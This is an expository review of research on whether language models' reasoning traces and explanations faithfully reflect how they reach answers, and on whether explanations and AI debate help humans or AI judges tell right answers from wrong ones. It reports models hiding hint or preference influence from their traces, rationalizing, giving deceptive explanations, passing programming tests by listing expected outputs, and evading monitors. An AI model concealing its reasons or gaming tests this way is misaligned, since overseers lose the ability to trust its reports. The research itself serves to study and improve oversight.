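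The differences between models are too large to blame entirely on the classifier. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgments in 89.9% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale but only 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. Model size made little difference. The classifier also found that models were more likely to mention a hint that looked like cheating than one that appealed to an expert or to the model's own earlier answer. This is unfortunate because users often tell a model what they think but rarely give it stolen answers.

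Users may also never see what a model writes in its trace. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of final responses did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final responses are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the response doesn't learn about the hint.

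Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested subtler influences in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*. They gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received signs of someone's preference, such as whether they were liberal or conservative, either in the user's message or in the results of a tool such as email search. Some signs stated the preference outright, while others were raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

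For this test, mentioning the preference wasn't enough. The trace had to state an intention to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models did this less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The researchers calculated how many answers followed the preference without any such statement:

unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace says so)

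If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose this in their reasoning traces, 30% of all its answers follow the preference without disclosing it. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for preferences that came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. Telling them to name the source of everything they used narrowed it for seven models, but in four of them mainly because they disclosed the influence of the user's messages less often.

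Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. But an accurate trace need not mention a cue that had no effect, so part of the gap may exist because tools had less influence on the answers, rather than because the model was less open about that influence.

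They also had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the conversations and look for tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would have picked out the tailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning trace raised this by at most two percentage points, so the trace added little to what this monitor could detect from the question and answer alone.

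Faithfulness tests that use planted hints work only on models that follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests will stop working as models learn to ignore the hints. They note that in 2025 Anthropic reported having no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning.

### Changing the facts

Mayne and colleagues test explanations without trying to trick the model. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another, and their records differ only in age. Age must have affected the diagnosis, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

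They had 18 models explain yes-or-no decisions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Five other models then tried to predict the decision on a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

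If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation adds 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 33%. The 18 models scored from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations improved predictions on average.

Much of this help may come from reasons that any capable model would give. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell only slightly. Family averages ranged from 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and from 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The drop appeared in all five families, including Gemma, whose models write no reasoning trace beforehand, so a model's own explanation does seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanation lacks.

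Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

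Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas (6%) and most on diabetes diagnosis (43%). The researchers note that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that an average is weak evidence about the worst cases.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

A model may write a sensible reasoning trace without needing it. To test this, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces off partway, asked the model to answer immediately and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. They plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace provided, and used the area above this curve as their score.

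For example, suppose the answers match 50% of the time with no trace, 70% with half of it and, by definition, 100% with all of it. The area above the curve is then about 0.28. If the answers match 95% of the time with no trace and 97% with half, the area is about 0.03. In that case the model had nearly always settled on its answer before writing the trace, which was close to a post-hoc explanation even though it came before the answer. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, Lanham and colleagues' scores ranged from under 10% on some tasks to over 60% on others.

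Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into traces. If the answer changes to match the mistake, the trace was guiding it, but if the model ignores the mistake, the test counts the trace as unfaithful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that ignoring the mistake may be the better behavior, since the model still gives the right answer. This could also explain why some studies rate more accurate models as less faithful.

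Models seem to depend on their reasoning traces more when a task requires it, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links this to task difficulty. But the pattern varies by model. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), individual steps mattered to Kimi-K2.5's answer 39% of the time when it sorted news articles by topic, but only 1% when it did mathematics. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure reached 88%.

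However, Wang and colleagues' survey notes that Anthropic's hint experiments found traces to be less faithful on harder problems. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model that can't solve a problem in one step needs its trace but may also rely on a hint that the trace never mentions. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found some traces that misdescribed the reasoning but still influenced the answer, and others that mentioned a hint but had no effect on the answer.

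Even when a trace is accurate, the model's later explanation may not be. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted made-up thoughts into models' traces, such as the idea that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had adopted his name. The thoughts affected the models' responses, but the models didn't disclose this.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose three requirements for a faithful trace. It must be sufficient, so that the trace alone largely settles the answer. It must be complete, so that someone who has read the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the question. And it must be necessary, so that changing the trace changes the answer. If P is the prompt (the question and any hint), C the trace and A the answer, they write the first two as

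sufficient: H(A | C) is low

complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace, and I(P; A | C) is how much of that uncertainty also reading the prompt would remove.

A rationalization can meet all three requirements. Suppose a hint suggests that the answer is 12, and the model writes a flawed calculation that ends in 12, then copies the result as its answer. The trace determines the answer, so the prompt adds no further information about it, and changing the last line of the calculation would change the answer. Yet the trace never mentions the hint that caused the calculation to come out at 12.

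Jia and colleagues also checked their measures against a planted-hint test. When a hint changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged this 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A measure of how much the answer changes when the model has no access to its reasoning trace ranked the two models in the opposite order. Tests meant to measure the same property can therefore rank models differently on faithfulness.

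### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that tests like these measure a model's consistency rather than the faithfulness of its explanations. The tests compare some of the model's outputs with others, so they don't measure whether an explanation matches the computation inside the model.

An explanation can be consistent with a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. When Claude explains a sum by the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, anyone who believes it will correctly predict Claude's answers to other sums, as long as Claude adds correctly. Yet Claude apparently doesn't use that method. Accurate explanations can also be inconsistent with each other, as they would be if GPT-5.2 really applied its principle to the first dilemma and something else to the second. Randomness accounts for only part of such failures. Mayne and colleagues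 sampled two models' answers repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would have scored 78% for one and 91% for the other, while each model's explanations scored roughly 35%.

The objection casts more doubt on passed tests than on failed ones. If swapping two options changes both the answer and the reasons given for it, those reasons did not determine the answer. If the model passes, it may have reported its reasons accurately, or it may have used a different method that happens to produce the same results.

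### Looking inside the model

Researchers can avoid the objection by comparing an explanation with the computation, if they can find that computation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes predicting a model's answer from its internal activity before the model had written any of its reasoning trace. Pushing that activity in the direction associated with an answer changed the final answer far more than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. The early activity therefore helped determine the answer.

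Mirtaheri and Belkin applied a similar method to planted hints in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). A probe that read the model's internal activity before the trace began predicted the use of hints as accurately as a language model that read the entire trace. A probe that read the activity after the trace did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translated the internal activity behind each word of the trace into text, then trained a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

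An early signal of the answer doesn't prove that the whole trace is a rationalization. A person may also start with a hunch and then check it, and the check is real if it could have changed their mind. To find out what the model did, researchers need to follow its steps.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues map the steps that lead to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. They do this using a copy of the model whose parts, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. They then suppress or replace features in the original model to check the map.

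Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its exact last digit. Together they determine the answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, which is 95. The last-digit route works like an entry in a memorized addition table. A feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it favors answers ending in 5.

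The same feature is active in text that isn't obviously about addition. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

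Claude's account of carrying the 1 is partly right, since the schoolbook method also gets the last digit by adding 6 and 9. But the account replaces the rough estimate with a step that the researchers didn't find, so it isn't a faithful simplification, which would only leave something out. The difference would matter to someone trying to anticipate Claude's mistakes. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85 and can happen only in sums that need a carry, while a poor estimate could give 85 or 105 and could also happen in sums with nothing to carry.

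The account fits the definition of a rationalization, because it justifies an answer that the model reached in another way. But nothing suggests that Claude shaped it to defend this particular answer. Claude would presumably describe the same method for any sum, unlike the model that gave a new fact about throw-ins when the options changed places. The account seems best described as a failure of self-knowledge. Anthropic's guess that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately would account for this failure, but the map of the sum isn't enough to confirm it, because it doesn't cover how Claude produced the explanation. Researchers would have to trace that process too, and check whether any information about the two routes reached it.

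Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Their example shows that an explanation can describe the wrong method for a correct answer, but not how often this happens.

### Training models to be more faithful

The usual training doesn't reward faithfulness, but developers could add such a reward, as Hase and Potts (2026) do in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the trace and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, and training then favors the traces that led to correct predictions. This training discourages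 the model from omitting the professor's influence, but not from trusting the professor.

Hase and Potts measured how well the second model could tell when a cue had influenced the answer. Their score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it flagged and the share of uninfluenced answers it did not flag, so flagging every answer scores zero. Training raised the score for GPT-OSS-120B by about 35 points. Telling the model how the test worked, or having it reason for longer, helped much less.

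Training improved the second model's predictions by only two points on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. It also did not help with cues against an answer rather than for one. The model may have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to describe its reasoning accurately in general.

Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. One of their methods stops training from strengthening the direct connection between the question and the answer, so that the model has to learn through its trace. This made shortcuts more visible in the traces, including cases where a model passed a set of programming tests by listing the expected outputs. The method also adds no judge that the model could learn to satisfy. But they tried it only on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller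 than the largest that Gema and colleagues tested.

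## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations usually lead people to accept more of an AI's answers, whether or not the answers are right. They help people tell right answers from wrong ones much less reliably, and mainly when readers can check the explanation's claims.

### Problems the readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little besides the explanation to judge an answer by. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

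The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace instead, which is closer to what commercial chatbots show. The other two groups read explanations that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups read explanations arguing that the answer was right, and the other read arguments for and against it.

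Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that each group accepted and the precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Since half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers accepted:

wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − precision) / precision

The group that saw only the answers accepted 60.9% of the right ones, with a precision of 53.3%, so it accepted about 53% of the wrong ones (60.9% × 0.467 / 0.533). The rates below for the other groups come from the same calculation and are shown with discriminability (d′) and the acceptance criterion (c).

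| What people saw | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation made people better judges. The table supports the "persuasive" part better than the "not informative" part. People who read the trace or the one-sided explanation were more willing to accept answers (a lower c), but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a higher d′). Compared with people who saw only the answer, readers of the trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and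 only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Readers of the trace and readers of the two-sided explanation each judged 60.4% of answers correctly, against 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

By contrast, the two-sided explanation did not make people more willing to accept answers. This matters when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would for someone deciding whether to take a drug that an AI recommends.

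Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was lower with every type of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it.

The study is too small to settle any of this. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so chance could easily move it by five points. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 8 points with the answer alone and 21 with the trace or the two-sided explanation, but that difference could well be due to chance. Even the rise in overall acceptance, from 57% with the answer alone to 66% with a one-sided argument, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The main text reports no significance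 tests.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 57% of the traces, even though the traces came from the model that produced the answers and the one-sided explanations came from DeepSeek-V3, which did not. The traces may have left things out, but they were still more closely tied to how the model got its answers.

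People were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace helpful. Going by the published figures, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones when they called the trace helpful, compared with about 53% and 22% when they called it unhelpful. But their judgments might have affected their ratings, because they rated the trace after judging the answer, and anyone who had just rejected an answer had a reason to mark its explanation down.

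### Does persuasive wording matter?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) predicted before their experiment that more persuasive explanations would do more damage, but their results did not match the prediction.

In one experiment, 320 people made yes-or-no predictions about individuals from tables of facts. Half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a course, and the other half whether someone earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o made predictions too, and was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction. Others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared one word at a time so that people would read it. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

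The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral version. It was borderline for the somewhat persuasive version and smaller still for the extreme one, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme version.

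It may seem odd that following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate. In a task with two options,

accuracy = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × (1 − r₀)

where a is the AI's accuracy, r₁ is the share of its right predictions that people follow and r₀ is the share of its wrong ones. If a is 0.7 and people follow both kinds 5 points more often, their accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which a study this size could easily miss. If they follow the wrong predictions a little over twice as much more often as the right ones, the gain disappears. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance did come from wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when to ignore it.

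These explanations at least supported what the model had predicted. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied deliberately wrong AI feedback in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). They had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then showed them an AI's verdict on each headline and let them change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early model that is very weak by current standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants, but about half of them judged trivia instead of headlines.

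Even without an explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they didn't plan the comparison in advance and they measured how far each rating moved. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare verdicts doesn't have this problem, because the verdict and the explanation push ratings in the same direction.

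Some of the labels may also be wrong. One trivia example in the 2024 version marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its "deceptive" explanation says the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact orange. This may be a single slip, and it doesn't affect the main results, but it shows how easily researchers can make mistakes when deciding which explanations are honest.

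Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when the reasons in a deceptive explanation wouldn't support its verdict even if they were true. The drop was about 0.35 points, roughly the amount the explanation had added to their belief. The researchers found no such protection for true headlines that the AI called false. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer, made no significant difference to how well people resisted deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

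One recommendation is to teach people to spot invalid arguments. But a more capable model can write valid arguments with false premises, and checking the logic won't reveal that the premises are false.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written explanations helped greatly on one kind of task and not at all on another. The participants were university science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

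In one experiment, 27 students worked on RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. They answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

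The researchers then compared separate groups of 20 students on ten puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students on their own got 24.6% right, and those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Neither written explanations nor heat maps nor the AI's probabilities for each option led to significantly better results than the AI's answer alone.

The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI, this time ChatGPT-5, again got six out of ten right. Each group had 20 students.

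| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanation followed its right answers more often and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanation was informative and not merely persuasive. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

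The result needs repeating because it comes from only 20 students per group and ten questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. Still, the 24-point difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss.

It also conflicts with older work. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people answered LSAT questions and judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. People working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations helped no more than showing how confident the AI was, and they made people rely on the AI more even when it was wrong.

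Two things may account for the difference. ChatGPT-5 may have explained the logic better than the experts did, since the expert explanations from the earlier research again helped only a little when Cohen and colleagues reused them. ChatGPT-5's stated confidence was also useless, because it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. In 2020 the AI's confidence gave people much of the information an explanation might have provided, but in 2026 it didn't, so the explanation had more to add.

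Even when AI advice improves people's results, they often miss much of the gain they could have made. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered 36.0% of LSAT questions correctly on their own and 46.1% with advice from a language model that was wrong half the time. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it, so they got about 39% of the possible improvement.

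### Experts and beginners

The reader's knowledge also matters, though the evidence is less clear than the headline results suggest. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V wrote these explanations post hoc. It had not made the predictions and had no access to the real reasons for them.

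Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. When the AI was right, they raised accuracy by 13.4 points, against 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, against 14.6. Since the AI was right about ten images in 12, the overall gain with written explanations was

10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7 points

while the prediction alone gained about 4.8. The overall differences between the four kinds of help were not significant, and any advantage of the written explanations depended on the accuracy of the AI. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time.

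The explanations of wrong predictions rarely mentioned features that weren't in the picture. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. This is a real warning sign, and the mole was somewhat uneven. A layperson could see the unevenness but had no way to know how much unevenness matters.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI. The physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that physicians resist an AI's mistakes.

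This resistance may be partly an illusion, because people who are right about one case in nine have little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and people who knew more about skin disease followed it less blindly.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a survey in which 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct AI advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of them managed to overrule the tool when it was wrong. Those who knew more about dermatology did better, so knowing the specific subject seems to offer more protection than being a doctor.

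When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's suggestion before they had made their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose, with the largest increase (19 points) for written explanations. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu thinks clinicians and laypeople differ because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. A clinician who sees the suggestion first, like the layperson, has no diagnosis of their own to check it against.

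Explanations can also help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared dermatologists' diagnoses when they saw only an AI's prediction and when they also saw its explanation. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanation. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it was no larger for the less experienced dermatologists.

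### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory to account for mixed results like these. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, regardless of how well it describes the AI's reasoning. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, so no method of explanation could help much with them.

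If an AI reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. If it predicts that a student will pass a course because she studies ten hours a week, the reader can confirm the ten hours but not the prediction.

Most of the experiments fit this theory. The facts that Marusich and colleagues gave people did not settle whether a student would pass, and explanations didn't make people's predictions more accurate. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it, and an explanation in words can point to the sentence that matters. A RAVEN matrix also contains everything needed, but the reader has to turn a verbal explanation back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. Danry and colleagues' participants couldn't confirm the facts in an explanation, but they could notice when those facts didn't support the verdict, and only this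 made false headlines less convincing. A dermatologist can judge whether a mole's uneven edge is worrying, but most other people can't. So whether an explanation lets someone check an answer depends on the person as well as the task.

But the theory is hard to refute if people decide what counted as verifiable after seeing the results. LSAT explanations helped little in 2020 and a lot in 2026, and one could always explain this by supposing that the earlier ones were harder to check. A real test would rate in advance how easily particular readers could check each explanation, then see whether the ratings predicted who benefited, which none of these experiments did.

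Explanations can also help people who can't check anything. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, random highlights helped users because they looked silly whenever the model was wrong. Something similar may have happened with Palod and colleagues' reasoning traces. Someone who can't solve a physics problem may still notice muddled reasoning, which may be more common when the answer is wrong. This would explain why people judged well when they found a trace unhelpful.

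That kind of help lasts only as long as wrong answers look worse than right ones. Training an AI to win people's approval can remove that difference, as it seemed to do in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Checking an answer directly, for example by multiplying 89 by 97, still works however the AI was trained. Fok and Weld's theory is therefore too strict about when explanations help, but it explains much more convincingly when they will keep helping.

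Two-sided explanations give readers specific counterarguments to check, but readers who can't check either side have to go by which one sounds better. Palod and colleagues had a single model write both sides in one text. Having two AIs answer each other over several rounds might expose more weak points.

### AI judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations change how models judge answers. They used JUPE, a set of questions about images such as medical scans and charts. They gave 14 models that can read both text and images a question, its image and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They then repeated the test with an added explanation supporting the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The models always had the image, so they could in principle check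 every answer against it.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification, written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, judges rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Their rejection of right answers fell almost as much, so they mostly just became more willing to accept answers. The criterion, c, fell by about 0.4, and a lower c means more willingness to accept. Average d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rose by less than 0.1, which is within the margin of error. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

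The judges also changed some of their most confident verdicts. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it later accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time if a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% of the time if generic filler text was added instead.

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, ranging from threats to packing in information, and did no better than the plain justifications. Cai and colleagues had other models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Similarly, Marusich and colleagues found that a neutral explanation increased people's reliance at least as much as a persuasive one. Removing the persuasive rhetoric from a model's explanations would probably not remove much of their effect.

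The content of the explanations mattered. Filler text made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and a reasoning trace from a different question made all 14 much more likely to do so. The judges were therefore reading the explanations and responding to whether they supported the answer, but they gave that support too much weight compared with the picture.

Hard questions were only part of the problem. Cai and colleagues also wrote wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84% of those wrong answers when they had no explanation and 77% when they had a persuasive one. Fok and Weld's theory treats people's ability to verify an answer as the main limit, but these judges could verify the answers and sometimes still accepted the wrong ones.

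Evidence that seems to help people check answers can make them worse at it. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the judges rejected 50.3%. The box correctly marked the named object, but that object wasn't the right answer.

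The effect of explanations varied widely between models. When the judges saw explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points for the eight open-weight models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. It hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose for GPT-5.6 Luna, though explanations still misled Luna on the separate set of photographs.

Cai and colleagues tried several changes to the judges' instructions. Compared with explanations alone, telling a judge to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter, and telling it to answer the question itself first raised it by about an eighth. Zhou found a larger benefit from having a judge write down its own answer first. Neither instruction worked for every model. The conservative one raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points, to above its level without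 any explanation, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

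## Does hearing two AIs argue help a person find the truth?

Hearing two AIs argue usually helps a person find the truth more than hearing a single AI that may be defending a wrong answer. In most experiments that compared the two methods, people's judgments were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Judging such a debate is much easier than judging one whose reasoning the judge can't follow.

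### Why lying might be the harder job

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Each AI states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would not have noticed alone.

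The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who wants to win should be honest. They wrote that only experiments could show whether the claim is true for a particular kind of question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument on which the debaters still disagree, rather than compare every destination.

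Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can't count them all but can make her say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that range too. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For the primes below a billion, the same procedure takes about thirty rounds.

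Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE includes many problems whose answers such a judge could not check with the help of only one expert.

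Irving and colleagues' debate proposal makes several assumptions about the human judge. The judge must give up a false belief when an argument defeats it, although people tend to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. The judge must also recognize whether the last small step of an argument is valid, even if it involves unfamiliar concepts. And because a debate follows only one line of argument, the judge must let one exposed flaw decide it, even if the same debater made another point that the judge found moving. The proposal also assumes evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Using two copies of the same model would solve this.

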